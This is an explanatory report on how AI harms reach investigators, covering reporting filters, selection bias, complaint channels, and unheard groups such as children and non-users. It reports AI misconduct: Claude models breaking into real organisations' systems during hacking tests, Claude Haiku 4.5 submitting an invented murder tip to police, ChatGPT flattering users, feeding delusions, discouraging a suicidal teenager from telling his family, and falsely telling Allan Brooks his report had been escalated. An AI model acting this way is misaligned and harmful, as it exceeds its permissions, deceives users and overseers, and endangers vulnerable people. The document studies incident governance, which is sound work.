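# Whose Reports Reach AI Safety Investigators, and How the Gaps Distort Their Conclusions

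## What stands between an AI harm and the person who investigates it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, a face-recognition match might send police to the wrong man's door, or a software agent might break into a computer unrelated to its task. An incident review is the inquiry that may follow, and the investigator is whoever carries it out, inside or outside the company. The investigator tries to find out what the system did, why, how often the same thing has happened, and to whom.

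Investigators seldom see harms occur. In most cases, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and report it to a person who can act on it. Many harms never reach that person, and those that do are not representative. An investigator who treats them as representative will misjudge how common a harm is, what it usually looks like and who bears it.

### Who investigates

Company safety teams hold the best evidence, because they can read the logs. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional network. It did so because a competitor, OpenAI, had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and got into another firm's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports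 that in six of the runs Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so neither could have reported it.

The case also shows that the answers can change during a review. Anthropic first attributed the intrusions mainly to a misconfiguration in which the prompt told Claude it had no internet access when it did. The company then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. In its follow-up, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a wider search that brought the number of incidents to four.

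Outside evaluators work under contract with the companies. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and METR will publish its results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive had promised them employee-level access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce describes its task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. This work is useful, but a member of the public has no obvious way to bring a complaint to it.

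The editors of public databases have no inside access. The best known of these databases, the AI Incident Database, is modeled on aviation's accident records. But while aviation has specialist teams who examine the wreckage, the AI database relies on news articles, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights*. Its editors can judge whether a story is plausible, but they can rarely tell what went wrong inside the system. They have asked companies to respond to the entries about them, but only 5.8% of new incidents have drawn a response.

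Regulators depend largely on what companies tell them. The EU's AI Act gives a firm between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 allows fifteen days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Neither deadline helps with a harm that the firm never noticed. Courts can investigate more thoroughly, but only for people who sue. They may do so in the suits that families have brought over suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

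Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, distinguish between analyzing a single incident and analyzing many together. This distinction matters to anyone who relies on reports. Investigators can establish what happened and why from one well-documented case, but to work out how often it happens, and to whom, they also have to account for the cases that never reach them.

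### The filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from a harm to an entry in a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. To illustrate this path with an invented case, a retired man in Porto who takes a blood thinner asks the chatbot on his health insurer's website, in Portuguese, whether he should stop the tablets before having a tooth out. The chatbot tells him to stop for ten days, and on the eighth day he has a stroke.

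*Detection* requires a harm that somebody can notice, such as a stroke, and many harms don't meet that requirement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives emotional dependence and subtle persuasion as examples of harms that build up slowly and rarely produce a single event to report. Automated monitoring fills only part of the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure excludes incidents that both missed.

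*Attribution* means connecting the harm with the AI. The hospital's notes correctly record that the patient stopped his anticoagulant, but they don't mention the chatbot. Unless a doctor asks him why he stopped, the statistics will count him as a patient who did not take his medicine. Familiarity with the technology also matters. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered accounts of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, warns that less technical users may not realise that what they are seeing is worth mentioning.

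*Recording* requires that a trace of the event exists and survives. The insurer's chat window keeps no history for visitors who have not logged in, and the insurer deletes its own logs after thirty days. The man happened to have sent his daughter a screenshot. Longer storage would help investigators, but logs of what people type are sensitive, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover identities from anonymised data.

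*Disclosure* happens when the record reaches someone who passes it on. The daughter has the screenshot, the time and the will to report it. Others lack one of these or are not free to speak, like the professional developers in *Scheming in the wild* whose employers' confidentiality rules keep their transcripts private. Children rely entirely on other people. In all 1,331 incidents, the account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, never from the child. Companies withhold information for their own reasons. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that a voluntary scheme will not work if firms expect to be fined for what they report.

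The next stage is *capture*, in which somebody has to send the daughter's story to the database after a local paper prints it. Mengesha and colleagues found that most contributors do this passively, submitting articles they happen to read. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. So the man's stroke enters the database if someone in this rather small group follows the Portuguese press or runs a translated search.

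*Scope* depends on how an incident is defined. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so the stroke counts. If a pharmacist had caught the advice in time, the database would still accept the case, but it would fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers only harm that has happened.

Companies triage the reports they receive, sorting them into those to pursue and those to close. The daughter also complained to the insurer, where a customer-service agent filed her message under "dissatisfied with information", sent an apology and closed the ticket. The firm that built the underlying model never heard about it. The agent may not have been careless, since every alert or complaint takes time to pursue, and staff who tried to pursue them all would get through very few.

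Even correct triage can hide an AI incident from investigators. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That label was correct for a made-up murder tip, but the tip was probably the only trace of an AI incident that the police had. They learned what it was on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

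### The arithmetic of missing reports

A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases that exist. Survivorship bias is the selection effect that comes from studying only cases that passed a filter, as when a company draws lessons only from the bug reports it accepted.

Three more terms make the problem exact. Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there was, counted for example in users or conversations. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. The reporting rate is the share of harms, of a given kind or in a given group, that produce a report. Multiply them and everything cancels except the number of reports:

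reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

This is true by definition as long as each report stands for one real harm. A count of reports alone can't determine any of the three factors. If the count doubles, the system may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or newspaper coverage may have prompted more people to report harms.

Estimates from Mengesha and colleagues show how far the factors can diverge. US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in roughly 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching individual cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six. Exposure tripled, the harm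 rate fell to 0.56 of its former level, and the reporting rate rose by a factor of 1.8. Multiplied together, these changes tripled the number of reports even though the technology had become safer per conversation.

These numbers are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot and compare different units, harmful conversations and suicides or injuries in the news. Mengesha and colleagues put only a 59% probability on the interpretation that use is growing while harm per conversation falls. But even large errors would not change the order of magnitude of the reporting rate, which is around one case per million harmful conversations. For comparison, Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems.

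Reporting rates can fall so low because a harm has to pass every filter in turn, and the chances of passing multiply. The table shows this with invented numbers for two groups, each with 100,000 harmful conversations. The second group's conversations are half as likely as the first group's to pass each of the four filters. Each percentage is a share of the conversations that passed the previous filter.

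| Step | First group | Remaining | Second group | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user recognises the conversation as harmful | 50% | 50,000 | 25% | 25,000 |
| The user blames the AI | 20% | 10,000 | 10% | 2,500 |
| The user reports it | 10% | 1,000 | 5% | 125 |
| Someone able to investigate reads the report | 30% | 300 | 15% | about 19 |

Both groups suffered the same number of harms. The first group reports 1% of them, and triage then cuts those 1,000 reports to 300. The second group is half as likely to pass each of the four steps, which makes its cases a sixteenth as likely to get through, and about 19 do. Smaller disadvantages also compound, so a group that is 10% less likely to pass each step ends up with about a third fewer cases than the first group. Fixing one step leaves most of the gap. If the second group became as likely as the first to file a report, and nothing else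 changed, 38 of its cases would get through, an eighth of the first group's 300.

The 19 are also unlikely to be typical of their group. People who get past four filters despite poor odds probably had a worse injury than others in the group, more free time, or a relative who knew whom to write to.

### Too few, unrepresentative, false

A body of reports can be too small, unrepresentative or partly false, and each fault needs its own repair.

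Suppose every harm had the same 1% chance of producing a report. The reports would be few but representative, and anyone who knew the rate could estimate the number of harms by multiplying the number of reports by 100. Rare harms could still be missed, because a type of harm with 50 cases would have a 60% chance of producing no reports. Getting more reports would solve that problem.

Collecting more reports does not make an unrepresentative set representative, and it can make the problem worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, describes two ways this happens. Public attention adds reports to the AI Incident Database whether or not harm has increased, while incidents that have become routine drop out of the news. And companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so the company that looks hardest can appear to have the worst product.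 News-based databases also lean towards large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of the 1,901 incidents it analysed. Investigators need a different source of cases, or some knowledge of who is missing from the reports.

A false report describes something that did not happen, or that the AI did not cause. Like false reports, duplicates inflate the count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so a later article about an old event can create a second entry. Lawsuits also need careful handling, because a sound legal theory does not prove an allegation. Checking reports is the remedy, but strict checking makes the other two faults worse. A company that opens no case without a transcript will keep out most invented reports, but it would also have rejected the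 report from the man in Porto if he had not happened to send his daughter a screenshot.

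## Which user complaints do AI companies notice?

Someone who is unhappy with a chatbot can press a thumbs-down button, file a report, write to customer support, post a screenshot or try to reach the chief executive. The company can also search conversations for problems before anyone complains. Different people read the messages sent by each route, and a message that causes alarm on one can go unnoticed on another. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because the company, a former employee and the New York Times have described in detail what went wrong with ChatGPT in 2025.

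### The channels

The main routes into OpenAI work like this:

| Route | Who can use it | What it records | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Anyone using ChatGPT | Approval or disapproval of one reply | Software, which adds the ratings up |
| Report button or web form | Users, and for a shared chat anyone with the link | The content, a category and a description | Automated systems and a trained team |
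| Support email | Anyone | Whatever the sender writes or attaches | An automated screener, then support staff |
| Public post | Anyone on the platform | A screenshot or a story | Other users, and company staff if it spreads |
| Message to an executive | Anyone who finds an address | Whatever the sender writes | The executive, and whoever gets the forwarded copy |
| Automated flag | Nobody; software scans the chats | Text that resembles something on the company's list | Software, and a small team for threats to other people |

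OpenAI's help page says the report form is for content that may break the terms of use or the law. That description fits instructions for a weapon, but it is harder to apply when a woman's husband has spent three weeks hearing from ChatGPT that he is a prophet, because no single message breaks an obvious rule. She also may not have the chat. If he has shared it through a link, she can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*

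The French company Mistral AI accepts reports of anything the user considers harmful. But according to its *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, users who file a report give the company a worldwide right to access both sides of the conversation and use it to improve its services. Investigators need that transcript, but a user whose chat covers an illness or a failing marriage may decide not to send it.

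Even a report that fits the form may get no answer. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Its researchers got ChatGPT to produce harmful replies about suicide and eating disorders, in some cases by adding that the material was for a presentation. They then sent the 20 worst replies separately to OpenAI through the form it directs EU users to. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one answer in two weeks, which did not make clear which report it was about. Twenty reports from one account on one day are a small test, and OpenAI may have read some of the others without replying. But the sender can't tell, and has little reason to report again.

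### The flattering update

Thumbs ratings, unlike the other routes, feed directly into the product. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's replies and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. For an update in April 2025, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings. It also used these ratings to judge the finished model in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings and habits with those of users on the old version. If users' approval is a poor guide to what is good for them, the tests have the same flaw as the training and won't reveal it.

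For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They found that one of the first signs of trouble came in March, a month before that update, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails. The emails came from people who said that ChatGPT understood them better than any human being and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman passed the messages on to several senior colleagues and told them to find out what was going on.

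The people who wrote these emails were thrilled with the product, not complaining about it, and a support agent could easily have filed the emails as praise. The emails probably stood out because several arrived at once in the inbox of somebody who could order an inquiry.

Meanwhile OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers had built many candidates and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. The team thought it praised users extravagantly and did too much to prolong the conversation. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

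The two accounts of this decision differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had found the model "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, a few people with a hunch were arguing against favourable numbers. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have measured the problem, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

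ChatGPT's most vocal users quickly complained in public that it had become absurdly flattering, and one got a reply praising the potential of a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI's initial post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, the company named users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely cause. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that, together with other changes, the ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that several changes may each have contributed and that users' stored memories sometimes made the effect worse. The Times gave a simpler explanation, that the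 company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

An invented example shows why the ratings didn't reveal the problem. Suppose 10,000 people test a new version, and ten of them become delusional. Those ten send 200 messages a day each, while everyone else sends ten. If all users rate the same share of the replies they receive, the ten make up 0.1% of users but supply about 2% of the ratings. Ordinary users approve of 80% of the replies they rate, while the ten, who are enthralled, approve of 95%. Overall approval is therefore 80.3%, slightly higher than it would have been without the ten. They also return every day, which improves the other number OpenAI was watching.

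OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Both changes address the failure because they give weight to evidence other than users' approval. Its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is less convincing, because someone with a delusion can stay satisfied for weeks. The company also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch, but these volunteers may well resemble the vocal users it had already heard from.

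The rollback shows how little the public complaints had covered. The outcry was about HH, and OpenAI answered it by going back to GG, a version from late March, and telling users that its behaviour was more balanced. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people went on using a model that OpenAI knew was too flattering.

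The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI was receiving approval from millions of contented users but could not see the scale of these crises. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

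Some of those people also received advice that made a complaint less likely. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions, and they might have raised the alarm. He took his life in April. In August, after his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

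### Complaints that spread, and complaints that don't

OpenAI withdrew HH within days of releasing it. Its response to the delusions did not come until August, five months after the emails to Altman. It then replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) compared two problems, sycophancy and "spiritual delusions", while the second was still unresolved. People posted about sycophancy mainly on Twitter (now X). Accounts of spiritual delusions appeared at about the same time on Reddit, then in national magazines and newspapers. Many of those cases had been going on for weeks, so the late-April update could not have been their only cause.

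The more obvious reason for the difference, which Dai and colleagues give first, is that a rollback could fix the sudden jump in flattery, while the delusions were probably a more complicated problem. They also suggest, as conjecture, that the difference was partly due to how the platforms aggregate complaints. Likes and retweets served as a rough count, and for a few days they showed that a great many people had seen the same behaviour and disliked it. A Reddit thread or a magazine feature presents one person's story at length, and readers may find it harrowing but still not know how many other people have had the same experience.

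Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI had at least one simple option, which was to return to a version before GG, but it kept GG for its other strengths. Nobody knows how many of the delusions an earlier version would have prevented. Still, OpenAI might have decided differently if there had been a hundred thousand angry posts about GG.

Sycophancy was also unusually easy to show to other people. It affected nearly everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and anybody could quickly produce a funny example. Dai and colleagues point out that many of the posts came from users who were playing with the model like amateur testers, rather than from customers with a problem. One prompt combined maths with "pickle rick", a cartoon character. Other posts described more serious behaviour, such as support for conspiracy theories. By contrast, a delusion that builds over three weeks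 and a thousand messages doesn't fit into a screenshot, and a stranger can't reproduce it. The same goes for a fault that affects only speakers of one language or patients with one disease.

Complaints go viral when they entertain or enrage people, which has little to do with how much harm lies behind them. An investigator who read only the posts from that April weekend would have correctly concluded that the update was real, recent and widespread, but might also have concluded that the typical victim was an annoyed professional with a silly business idea.

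Complaints can push a company towards the more harmful product. When GPT-5 arrived, some users protested that it was cold and that losing the old model was like losing a friend. In mid-October Altman gave way, saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and customers can now choose a friendlier personality. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

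The protesters were sincere, and some may have had good reasons to miss GPT-4o. But people whom GPT-5 had kept out of trouble had no reason to write in, so evidence of that benefit had to come from outside tests. A team of Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

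OpenAI had seen something similar in 2020 with Replika, an app that used its technology to create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, but their dependence came to light when Replika began to charge for erotic messages. Distraught customers then wrote in forums that they needed their Replikas to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Users rarely complain about emotional dependence while they can keep using the product as before. Companies see it when they raise the price or change the product, and by then users are asking for more of the product.

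### Allan Brooks tries to file a report

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian father of three, spent nearly a month in conversation with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Wilkins's *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* describes how Brooks went without food and sleep and emailed safety officials across North America about his findings. The emails were evidence of an AI incident, but they were about a mathematical emergency, so officials who read them would have had to guess that a chatbot was the problem.

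Brooks broke free with the help of a competing chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then did what every reporting system needs users to do: he recognised the harm, correctly identified its cause, kept the complete record and tried to tell the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, and described what happened to the report in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

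Brooks told ChatGPT that the matter needed to go to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When he asked whether this was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

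Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT did not have this ability, but he told Fortune, in remarks that Wilkins quotes, that the messages were so convincing he wondered whether he was mistaken. An ordinary user lacks that inside knowledge, and one less suspicious than Brooks would have closed the chat believing that the company knew. Another distressed user, who died in a confrontation with police that April, believed that he was sending messages to OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. Nobody receives these reports, and the users who think they have sent them have no reason to try again.

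Brooks next wrote to the support department. He described severe psychological harm, warned that others might be less lucky, and offered the full transcripts. After an exchange with an automated screener, OpenAI sent him instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and managing its stored memories. He replied that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked OpenAI to send it to the safety or legal team. OpenAI then explained that chatbots can make things up and encouraged him to give problematic responses a thumbs-down. He wrote again, attaching files of excerpts, but OpenAI still did not engage with the details.

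The advice about the thumbs-down shows how triage can discard most of the information in a complaint. Brooks offered a million words of evidence, a date range and his own testimony. Support directed him to a button that records disapproval of one reply. If he had pressed it, his month would have entered the statistics as a single negative rating, alongside any positive ratings he had given while he believed the replies.

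Adler sympathizes with the support staff, many of whom are not equipped to help people in crisis, and notes that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions. He recommends training chatbots to be honest about their own abilities and staffing support teams properly. He also found that OpenAI could have discovered the problem without Brooks's complaint, because its own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages when applied to the transcripts.

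Brooks was persistent and had good evidence, but that was not enough to get his report through support. One case can't establish how often support loses a serious report. Brooks's experience became widely known because the Times profiled him, and a reporter then put him in touch with Adler.

### Reading chats without waiting for a complaint

OpenAI now searches conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it has estimated from a sample how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Searching avoids much of the bias in complaints because it can find users who don't complain because they are happy with the chatbot or too ill. But it finds only what the company has decided to look for. The investigations team's old list, for example, consisted of fraud, influence operations and child exploitation.

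How OpenAI responds to a flagged conversation depends on the subject. Its help page on problematic content says that the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and in rare cases bans the account. It can do any of these without a person asking whether the user has come to harm. But Gizmodo reported that conversations in which someone appears to be planning to hurt others go to human reviewers, who can refer an imminent threat to the police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as calling the reviewers "a small team".

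Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, whose experience opens the account, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. With such a backlog, the software's ranking of the chats largely determines which cases a person ever sees. A better detector that raises more flags will lengthen the queue unless the company also hires more readers.

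OpenAI employs far more people to read chats for another purpose. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users, sometimes with the whole conversation in front of them. Internal documents show the contractors training the model to be less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Such review could correct the bias in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the contractors are not the people being flattered.

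Contractor review is less useful for finding people who need help. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read anything, although sensitive details can still get through. This protects users, most of whom probably don't know that strangers may read their chats, but it also means that a contractor grading a reply to somebody like Brooks has no name to follow up.

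Flags can also go to someone outside the company. OpenAI introduced alerts that tell parents when a child indicates plans for self-harm, which would give the family a chance to act and, if necessary, to complain. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that the safeguards had not worked as intended. A parent who relies on these alerts may assume that no alert means the child is not planning self-harm.

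A case that reaches the right people inside a company may still go no further. Victims of the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada allege that OpenAI knew the attacker was planning it and decided, after a contentious internal debate, not to warn the authorities, according to Mother Jones (2026). OpenAI, which also faces a criminal investigation in Florida, denies wrongdoing.

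## Which affected people stay silent or go unheard?

Allan Brooks knew that a chatbot had harmed him, kept the transcript and found an address to write to. Many affected people lack that knowledge, a transcript or an address, or have all three but decide that reporting isn't worth it. Others never used the AI system and have no account to complain from. Investigators need to know why people didn't report, because a remedy for one reason often does nothing for another. For example, a simpler form doesn't help somebody who doesn't know that anything went wrong.

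### Reasons for silence

Some people don't know they have been harmed. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, took action against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa voice recordings after their parents had asked the company to delete them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, cites the case. A parent who had made the request would naturally assume the recordings had been deleted.

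Discrimination is hard to detect from a single case. An applicant whom a lending algorithm turns down sees only their own refusal, which may be fair. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may not know whether a system treated them wrongly until they can compare their experience with other people's. Few would think a single refused loan worth reporting as an AI incident.

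Other people notice the harm but don't know that AI was involved. In one example from the study of children, a school face-recognition system made a wrong match and flagged a student as a truant, which affected the student's academic record. A parent who finds an unexplained absence will probably complain to the school office. Even if the complaint gets the record corrected, nobody who investigates face recognition will hear of it.

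People who blame an AI system for harm need somewhere to report it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU and California had AI-specific reporting duties in force in May 2026, with New York to follow in 2027, and no other jurisdiction encouraged voluntary reports. Someone in Lagos or Manila can write to the company or find a journalist. Young users have a harder time. In 2023 Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, and the Washington Post's tests found that it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. To report such a conversation, a 13-year-old would have had to judge it improper, find out how to report it and be willing to describe it to strangers.

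Fear and shame silence people who could easily report. The 2021 *Top Ten Scams Report* from Fraud.org, an American site that collects complaints about scams, says many victims keep quiet because they are embarrassed or afraid that friends and relatives will find out. The report doesn't measure this, but the claim is plausible, and it applies more strongly to some AI harms. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then circulated in messaging groups. A girl who reports such a picture has to draw adults' attention to an image she wants to disappear.

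Organisations also have reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude misused other people's websites, but doesn't name the owners. Anthropic explains that the owners had asked not to be named, and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems.

Other people stay silent because they expect nothing to come of a report. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got one answer to its 20 reports, and a private person would surely have given up sooner. This affects reports of near misses most. A patient who notices that a chatbot has given the wrong dose, and checks the leaflet, has lost two minutes. Reporting the mistake would take longer and wouldn't benefit that patient, though it could protect a later one who doesn't check.

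Finally, some affected people are not users. The girls in Almendralejo had never opened the app, so any report button inside it was available to the students who had made the pictures but not to the girls. Non-users are sometimes heard, though. In 2025 a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. He hadn't chosen to use the system either, but an armed response at a school is public and dramatic, and the case quickly entered an incident collection. Non-users are much less likely to be heard when the harm is less visible.

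### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false homicide tip sent to Philadelphia police came from an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks for random web pages and carried them out. Nobody in Philadelphia had asked Claude for anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's rules banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms.

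On 18 July 2026 the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police invite tips from the public. The page did not describe a perpetrator, but the model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It added that the police should get in touch if this was relevant.

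The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, so it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which would have vetted it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September. It shut down the process and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on 7 October, met them the next day and published its report on 9 October.

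The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, and for the first 72 Anthropic did not know about the tip either. A strict deadline for telling affected outsiders could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. The rest came from the company's failure to notice what its own model had done. Nobody else was in a position to notice sooner, as the message the police had looked like the junk any public form attracts.

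Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. The police accepted that their safeguards had limited the damage, but objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a killing. Both positions are reasonable. The consequences were small because the tip was marked as spam and went no further. Had it got through, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or started asking questions about a man who lived on that street.

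Of the outsiders, that man and the victim's relatives had the least access to any reporting channel. They had no contact with Claude and could not have known that the tip existed. The police spoke of "grieving families", but Fortune and The Straits Times quote only the police and Anthropic.

Even the police force's identity is public only because the force spoke up, as Anthropic's report doesn't name it. The report also covers websites of other federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic says it notified each one. Fortune mentions one such case, in which the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Agencies that made no statement remain anonymous, so outsiders can't check Anthropic's account against theirs. News coverage doesn't reliably fill the gap. The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected, whereas Anthropic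 says it briefed the White House.

### Children, as described by adults

Children depend on adults to make the harm done to them public. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes no child's own account in any of its 1,331 cases, and calls this "a substantive gap in the harm picture". Of those cases, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor of news stories, so in most of them an adult had to learn of the harm and a reporter then had to consider it worth covering.

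Adults pass on the harms to children that they themselves find alarming. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation make up 447 cases, a third of the total. These harms are grave, and the figure should not be read as exaggerated, but the researchers warn against concluding that they outweigh slower harms, such as dependence on a chatbot or lasting emotional trouble. Their coding scheme also has a category for desensitisation, which contains no cases. Perhaps AI rarely desensitises children, or perhaps nobody complains of it because a child who has become used to violent or sexual material no longer finds it upsetting. The coding could also contribute, since each case received only one code for harm to the individual, and a more striking harm would have been coded instead of desensitisation.

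Hearing from children themselves might change what investigators learn about a case, as well as how many cases they count. The study describes a fourteen-year-old who formed a relationship with a companion chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The relationship could have ended that way without any single message crossing a safety threshold. An adult who reads the logs afterwards can see what the chatbot wrote, but has to guess what it meant to the boy and why he kept going back. A living child in the same position may have a strong reason to say nothing, because a parent who found out might take the chatbot away.

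The data can't show which children are missing. The researchers did not code country or region, how each case became known, or the harmed person's role, so an investigator could not use the collection to compare, say, Spanish children with American ones, or cases that parents raised with cases that schools raised. The repositories also rely mostly on English-language sources.

### Measuring who complains

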